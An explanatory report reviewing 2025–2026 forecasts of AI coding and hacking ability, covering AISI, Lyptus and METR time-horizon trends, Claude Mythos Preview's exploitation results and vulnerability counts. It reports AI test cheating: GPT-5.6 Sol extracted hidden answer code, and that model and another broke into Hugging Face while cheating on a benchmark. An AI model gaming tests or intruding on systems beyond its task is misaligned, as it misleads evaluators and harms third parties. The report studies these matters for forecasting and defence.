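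The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and when it reviewed the 2025 forecasts, all the models it had tested had together solved 87%. A single model would have had to do as well as all of them combined to meet a forecast of 87%. Pimpale and colleagues' assumption that scores could reach 100% probably doesn't explain their overestimate. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to about 80%, and Claude Opus 5's later score of 97% suggests it was right.

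If at least 5% of the problems are faulty, a model should not be able to score 97% legitimately, so either the estimate of faulty problems is too high or models have learned some of the expected answers from their training text. OpenAI stopped using the test in early 2026 because of flawed problems and leaks into training data, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. A high score also overstates how useful the repairs are. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), people who maintain the software reviewed AI repairs that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them.

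### Computation used while answering

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method ignored computation used while a model answers. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, had shown that models could do better by reasoning at length before answering. Apart from one published result that used o1, the data came from models that didn't do this. The forecasts that missed were all too low, except the one for high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, which was too high.

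Longer reasoning is a less clear explanation for those errors. In Anthropic's tests on SWE-bench Verified, extended reasoning didn't raise Opus 4.5's score, which was 80.6% with it and 80.9% without. But turning off extended reasoning doesn't undo the training that came with it. Developers had begun to use far more computation to have models practise tasks and learn from the results, and neither a release date nor a Chatbot Arena rating measures this training directly.

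Extra computation clearly improved hacking scores. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench with ten attempts at each puzzle, compared with the 55% that TakeoverBench lists. Six months earlier, Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% with ten attempts. Forecasters of hacking ability therefore need to state how many attempts and tokens they allow.

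## The British estimates of how fast AI hacking ability doubles

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, has tested leading models since November 2023. It allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it measures how fast AI is improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two new models had far exceeded both trends.

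AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But a doubling time is easy to project forward, and anyone planning defences has a reason to do so.

### From task times to a doubling time

AISI's time horizon comes from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Some involve attacking a web application, and others working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours.

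AISI then runs each model on the tasks and estimates the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. Most other studies use a 50% threshold. Under METR's method, which AISI adapted, the two horizons are related like this:

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β, the steepness of the success curve, is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. If β is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was indeed eight months for both.

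The last step is to fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models over time and read off the doubling time. Some errors cancel out at this step. If the experts had overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would not change.

Errors that affect long tasks more than short ones don't cancel out, and there is reason to expect them. In a review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed human attempts were within a factor of three. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimated, so the horizons of the best models are probably somewhat too long. AISI has the same problem because it has few human times for its longest tasks.

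### Why the estimate fell

The eight-month figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Between early 2023 and mid-2025, the 50% horizon for hacking tasks rose from under ten minutes to over an hour. AISI called eight months an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so it already thought progress might be faster.

The February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so it leaves out the slower progress of 2023 and most of 2024. The human times also changed, because the earlier trend used only expert estimates. AISI describes the change from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration, and it probably was one, but given these differences it doesn't show that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February.

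To check how much the newer estimate depended on any one model, AISI removed each in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model has a large effect on the estimate, but it doesn't test whether a different starting date or set of tasks would change it.

### A forecast from 16 minutes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a little over six months later, in April 2026. Extending the two trends from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives these forecasts for the 80% horizon:

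| | 8-month doubling | 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 28 minutes | 40 minutes |
| September 2026 | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Date it reaches 8 hours | About January 2029 | About August 2027 |

Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it completed the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

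The forecasts start from Sonnet 4.5's score rather than from the fitted line. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking, so the line was probably higher than 16 minutes in September 2025. If it was at 32 minutes, the forecasts for April 2026 would be 55 and 81 minutes, which would still be far too low unless the six long tasks were very unrepresentative.

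However, those six tasks are too few to establish Mythos Preview's horizon. A model that can solve 80% of all tasks of that length would solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time, and even a model that can solve only 61% would do so about 5% of the time. More attempts at the same six tasks would not help much, because the estimate needs a larger number of different tasks.

The result doesn't set an upper limit either. To find the length at which success drops to 80%, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails, and Mythos Preview failed none of the long ones. Taking its horizon as exactly eight hours and comparing it with Sonnet 4.5's would give a doubling time of 1.3 months, but there is no sound basis for extending such a trend. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. Other measures, such as Epoch AI's cyber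 index, may be better for judging that.

A few long tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed the model's high scores on a few AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the high scores seemed legitimate.

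### Lyptus and METR

Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, has made the most similar estimate outside government. That estimate builds on work by Sean Peters, who applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks in mid-2025. Peters (2025) found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. Each model had only one attempt per task, which Peters later listed among the study's clear limitations.

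Lyptus then ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the doubling time as 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when given two million tokens per task.

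The two studies differ much more on the horizon itself than on its growth. Tracing Lyptus's recent trend back from three hours in February 2026 gives a little over an hour in mid-2025, more than ten times Peters's six minutes for the same period. AISI also had models passing an hour by then. Combining an early point from Peters with a later one from Lyptus would badly distort the growth rate. Going from six minutes to three hours in eight months would imply a doubling time of about seven weeks.

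The table compares these estimates for hacking with METR's for software.

| Estimate | Models since | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, hacking | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, hacking | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
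| METR, software | 2019 | 50% | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| METR, software | 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI notes that its 4.7-month estimate is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data. This is some evidence that the result from the narrow cyber suite isn't a fluke, but it is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because the studies tested many of the same models with similar methods. A change in how developers train models that speeds up progress in software is also likely to speed up progress in hacking.

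### Starting date and success threshold

The starting date makes the biggest difference in the table. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 nearly doubles the number of doublings per year in Lyptus's data and more than doubles it in METR's. A recent start better reflects how developers build models now, but it leaves fewer models to fit. Researchers can also choose the date after seeing where the line bends, which makes the new slope look more certain than it is.

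AISI's starting date may also have made ability seem to grow faster than it did. Fithian found that METR's software tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a model needs only a small gain in ability to get through that range. If AISI's 4.7-month trend is drawn through Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it covers almost the same range, from about 3 minutes in September 2024 to about 33 minutes in February 2026. If hacking tasks behave the same way, the 4.7-month doubling time overstates how fast ability was growing, and Mythos Preview's success on tasks of eight hours or more was a bigger advance than the earlier growth. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether AISI's tasks in this range are also nearly equally hard.

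An 80% success threshold gives a shorter horizon than a 50% threshold, so models take longer to outgrow the tasks. The two horizons also respond differently to small changes in the data. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

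The reason is that METR's curve puts the probability of failing a very easy task close to zero. When a model fails a few such tasks, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones. Other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

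METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models. An error that affects recent models more than earlier ones also changes the estimated doubling time.

### The token budget

When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent doubling time Lyptus estimated, that increase equals ten months of progress, though the model itself did not change.

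Part of the increase may come from giving the model a second try. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web page that summarises the study, the researchers used the larger budget only on tasks that the model had already failed. When METR tested GPT-5 on software tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the hacking tasks followed the same pattern, repeating the failed ones on the same budget would raise the success rate from 50% to about 58%. If success also falls with task length about as steeply as in METR's data, this could lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of more than two would come from the extra tokens.

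AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a more direct test, run with the security company Irregular. AISI let older and newer models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it. Both did better with more tokens, but the newer models gained more and could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than testers usually set. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

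The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. Such a model could look harmless if it were tested only with the smaller budget.

Newer models benefit more from a larger budget, so a fixed budget can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 1 hour on any budget, and a model released a year later has a horizon of 3 hours on a small budget and 10 hours on a large one. The doubling time is 7.6 months on the small budget and 3.6 months on the large one. Lyptus's researchers suspected that they were underestimating the rate of progress for this reason.

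AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit because without it the latest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, but attackers don't face it. Even with 50 million tokens available, the average attempt cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost under $60. For its simulated corporate networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks more would probably still improve results.

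Large token budgets may not help as much outside hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest this for some software tasks. In hacking, a model can often try something, see that it failed and try something else, so it can put the extra tokens to good use.

### Why reasoning models steepened the line

Reasoning models reason at length before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This suits hacking because it is easy to check whether an exploit works. AISI thinks step-by-step reasoning helps models break down complex problems and keep track of what they have learned, probably in combination with better supporting software. The reasoning and the software would both help most on long tasks, where a model without them is likely to lose track of what it is doing.

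AISI's steeper trend begins with the reasoning models, which is consistent with reasoning having sped up progress. But Lyptus's faster trend starts in 2024, several months before OpenAI released the preview of o1. Developers were also improving other things during this period, and none of these estimates isolates the effect of reasoning.

Lyptus's figures imply that a forecaster who extended the 2019–2023 trend from January 2024 would have predicted a horizon for February 2026 that was about six times too short. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 30 seconds in 2019, and the best models had one of just over 3 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 5.7 months from the start of 2024, it must have been about 9 minutes at the start of that year, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months between 2019 and 2023. At that slower rate, the horizon would have reached only about half an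 hour by February 2026.

More careful curve fitting would probably not have prevented this error. The slope of such a line depends on what developers were doing during the period it covers, and before late 2024 they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. The overall shape of the data also gave no sign of an acceleration. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted software horizons much better than a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

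A forecaster could have learned about the new training method from other sources, but would still have had to guess how much difference it would make. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviewed what had seemed good arguments for very fast progress that year. If reinforcement learning had scaled up well enough, models might already have had a 50% horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress did speed up, but by much less than those arguments had suggested. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

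The same reasoning gives some grounds for expecting a slowdown. As long as reinforcement learning takes up a small share of a developer's computing power, the developer can increase it tenfold without using much more computing power overall. Once it takes up half, it can't grow faster than the total for long. If the rapid growth of reinforcement learning steepened the line, the faster trend may not last, though Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed no sign of a slowdown.

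### Estimates since May 2026

AISI's July 2026 study estimates how long openly downloadable models take to catch up, but it gives no new doubling time. The best one tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is in the middle of the new range.

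That comparison depends less on the token budget than a time horizon does. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks instead of 70, each open model still matched the same closed models. But AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June raised a new difficulty, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

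| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Deciding whether to count cheating as a failure would be even more awkward in a test of hacking, since breaking into the testing software is itself a hack. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model does the assigned task, but could understate what the model might do to a real system.

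METR's November update added tasks that take people much longer, which had become necessary for measuring the newest models. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a January 2026 forecast for the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the reported result was at about the 80th percentile of that forecast before the year was over.

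No comparable update for hacking seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The latest published doubling times, AISI's 4.7 months and Lyptus's 5.7 months, both come from fits that exclude Mythos Preview and all later models.

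## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: whether its hacking ability was ahead of the trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because the model was so good at breaking into software. AISI found that the model exceeded both of the institute's doubling-time trends, but AISI's tasks were too easy to measure by how much. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking. A week before that estimate, the head of an industry-funded group had told Congress that there had been no sudden jump.

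### What Anthropic claimed

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw that someone could misuse) and then develop an exploit (code or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner hasn't allowed). Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both skills. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

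One of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost under $20,000 in total.

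The claim about exploits was more surprising. In March, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

Anthropic reports in the model's system card, the technical report released with it, that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes were not 181 different attacks. The test also left out some of the browser's defences. Overall, Mythos Preview could exploit four of the flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

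Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently, which is how Steinhardt, in his 2023 forecast, had expected hacking to improve.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could start fixing important software before attackers had a similar model. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations got access through Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in free use.

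### Seven months ahead, or on trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight line through models since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models may still be distinguishable even though the intervals overlap, because part of the uncertainty is about where the line runs, and moving the line would shift both leads in the same direction.

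Meserole, whose testimony called the forecast for software repair largely accurate, is executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the hacking abilities of the latest models "follow a longstanding trendline", and supported this with scores on SWE-bench Verified and a short history of AI systems finding real flaws. Without playing the abilities down, he argued that they should not have surprised anyone, and that policymakers who were surprised needed better channels for hearing from companies.

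In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from two days before Meserole testified, describes the model as continuing "a long-term trend". The two descriptions are compatible if the trend is only that models keep getting better at hacking, but they are harder to reconcile if the trend is a line with a known slope, which a forecaster needs.

### How test scores become months

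Indexes of this kind usually assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores on more than one to link the benchmarks together. The ability scale has no maximum.

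Suppose that a is 1 and that two models are one unit of ability apart.

| Benchmark | Weaker model (C = 3) | Stronger model (C = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0) | 95% | 98% |
| Hard (D = 4) | 27% | 50% |

On the easy benchmark the models look nearly equal, and a few faulty questions could wipe out the difference. This is roughly what happened in April. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploitation test was hard enough to measure it.

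Two harder tests appeared within weeks. ExploitBench has 41 real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. When every model used the same basic software, Mythos Preview was the only one to reach the top level, running code of its choice in the engine, and it did so on 21 flaws. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives a model two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Since some of these flaws can't lead to a full exploit, Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, which raises Mythos Preview's result from 17% to 27%.

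Once the models are on one scale, the lead in months is:

lead = 12 × (model's score − trend line's score on that date) / points gained per year

A model's lead in months depends on both its score and the slope of the trend it is compared with. Epoch AI's index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model 8 points above that trend would be about seven months ahead. At 6 points a year, the rate for models that don't reason before answering, the same 8 points would be a 16-month lead.

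The estimate also depends heavily on a few tests. Epoch AI attributes much of the lead to results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and an Anthropic test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). Weak models score near zero on the new tests and strong models score near the maximum on the old ones, so few scores are useful for comparing the difficulty of the two sets. Anthropic also ran the ExploitBench and ExploitGym tests of Mythos Preview itself, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results on their test.

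Anthropic's system card reports the same difficulty with the company's index of general ability. Most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left a wide margin of error. Anthropic split the trend in two and found that its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the split as before it, depending on where it placed the split. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. The index isn't specific to hacking, but it suggests that the model was above trend in general ability.

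### Why the two readings disagree

Meserole's main evidence, SWE-bench Verified, tests software repair and doesn't require a model to attack anything, so a model could be on trend there and still be well above trend at exploiting code.

Mythos Preview was also close to the test's maximum score. An S-curve through the forecasts that Meserole relied on, 87% for January and 90% for March, gives about 91% for early April, so the model's 93% was one or two months ahead. But near the maximum, one percentage point, or five problems, equals almost a month of progress on the curve, and even a model seven months ahead would have scored only about 97%. The result suggests a smaller lead in coding than in exploitation, but a few faulty problems could account for much of the difference.

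Meserole's history of discovered flaws is more relevant, though it doesn't obviously support him. In the summer of 2024, an AI system found one flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In late spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley used leading models to find 15 new flaws, and that August, Google reported 20. If growth from one to 20 in a year had continued, the count would have reached about 150 by April 2026, but Anthropic reported thousands. This calculation is very rough because the counts came from different teams with different budgets. Meserole never fitted a curve to them, so it's unclear what would have counted as off trend.

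Some of the disagreement arose because testers used different versions of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, from the stronger one that Project Glasswing's members received. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the early version and describes it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. AISI's simulations include a 32-step attack on a corporate network and an attack on an industrial control system.

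| Model | Corporate network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A reader comparing the first two rows could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Ten attempts per model is also a very small sample. If two equally able models had nine successes between them on the corporate network, they would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. The industrial result is more striking because no model had completed that attack before.

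On exploitation, Epoch AI has the stronger case. It fitted a line to tests of exploitation, whereas Meserole relied on a test of a different skill and a list of discoveries. He testified a week before Epoch AI published, but the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results had been available since 22 May, and he told the hearing that many public cyber benchmarks were near saturation. He was right that the direction had been visible for two years, but a security team could not have used that to predict whether this level of ability would arrive in April or November.

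### Finding flaws

Mythos Preview was much less clearly ahead of trend at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws organisations made public in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. At 21 notable organisations, high- or critical-severity entries were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 2,500 for July, five times the monthly record from before the announcement.

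The rise has continued across the whole catalogue. Organisations published about 106,000 entries from January to November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025, according to the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. They published 17,223 in November alone.

This far exceeded the central forecast from a fitted statistical model. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a nonprofit, predicted a median of 59,427 entries for 2026, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By 5 December the total had reached about 109,000, and at November's pace it will pass the top of the interval before the end of the month.

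But the number of published flaws depends on how hard people looked as well as how good their tools were. Project Glasswing paid for a huge amount of searching, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. If spending the same money on an older model would have turned up as many flaws, the surge is weak evidence of Mythos Preview's ability. The growth also began before the announcement. The catalogue had more entries in March than in April, though Anthropic and its partners were already using the model by then. Up to the end of April, the count exceeded one February projection, and *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output.

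A fair test would give different models the same code and the same budget, and the security company XBOW came close to doing this. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in XBOW's tests. Mythos Preview was also expensive, and giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced results as good or better for less money. A defender with a fixed budget may therefore have gained less from the new model than its scores suggest.

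The best-known sceptical result comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged another to be an ordinary bug and rejected the other three. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing.

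That comparison puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage because the earlier tools had already removed the easy flaws, as Stenberg acknowledged. Even a much better model might have found little. But security researchers sent in more suspected problems while Stenberg was drafting the post. If those were real, the code still held flaws that one scan with Mythos Preview had missed. Stenberg had no direct access to the model and relied on a report from someone who did, so a longer search might have found more.

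The clearer improvement is in how often a reported flaw is real. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that reviewers confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 serious findings they had checked by late May, or 91%. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model exploits flaws so well. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which saves developers what might be hours of checking.

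### Whether later models stayed above the line

AISI had asked whether Mythos Preview was an isolated jump. If it was, the old trend would catch up with the model in about November 2026, on Epoch AI's central estimate. So any model that was clearly better at exploitation than Mythos Preview before then was still above the old trend.

Claude Mythos 5 narrowly meets that condition. Anthropic released it in June and described it as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In July, Epoch AI placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol far above the old trend as well. That month, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws.

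CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks with many stages, has results for several of these models.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released by the end of September, scored twice as high as Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. OpenAI had announced in August that it couldn't rule out the highest danger level in its safety rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the model was its first to reach that level for hacking.

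GPT-6 Astra was therefore very probably above the old line too, which makes an isolated jump unlikely. It's harder to say how far above. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so the test that had shown much of Mythos Preview's lead over its rivals was saturated within about four months. Epoch AI's July reading came before GPT-6 and gives no figure for Anthropic's Fable 5 family, so it's unclear where those models fall relative to the line.

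Test makers are trying to catch up with the models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark to measure how much harm a jailbreak leads to, not just whether one is possible.

### What seven months cost defenders

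A security team relying on the old trend line would have expected this level of exploitation in about November 2026, seven months after it arrived in April. The lost time matters because fixing flaws is slow. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a developer and publishing the details, and seven months is more than one and a half of those periods. Epoch AI's interval for the error runs from three months, which is less than one period, to 13 months, which is nearly three.

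Restricting access gave defenders back some of that time, because attackers did not get the model when Anthropic announced it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had one by July, but OpenAI also limited access to the strongest hacking abilities. The time defenders gained therefore depended on OpenAI's decision as well as Anthropic's.

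Preparing too late is also riskier than preparing too early. A team that prepares seven months too early spends money on staff and scanning sooner than necessary but still ends up with safer software, while one that prepares seven months too late may face attacks on flaws it hasn't had time to fix. It therefore makes sense to plan for the early end of a forecast's range, which is possible only if the forecast gives a range along with its trend line.

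Much of the burden falls on organisations that never read such forecasts. Meserole singled out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often run outdated systems and were previously not worth a skilled attacker's time. A developer may fix a flaw within weeks of a report, but the fix doesn't protect a hospital until someone there installs it.

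## British government forecasts and the Zero Energy test of December 2026

Organisations without the time to follow AI forecasts can use official ones. In Britain these come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on defending against hackers. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network without human help. The government had not expected any model to do this until 2027.

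### Probabilities in words

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, covers the next two years. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected the largest gains in deceiving people, for example with more convincing emails, and almost none in moving through a network after the first break-in. Finding flaws and writing exploits would still rely on human experts. It considered more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. The NCSC assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and warned that one could change its conclusions.

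The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. It uses the same standard vocabulary, in which British intelligence analysts give each phrase a fixed range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI makes parts of hacking more effective and efficient |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI matters most by helping people find and exploit flaws |
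| Likely | 55–75% | Technical surprise |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences don't keep up |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for defence by 2027 |

The NCSC added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", though they would almost certainly experiment with automating parts of an attack.

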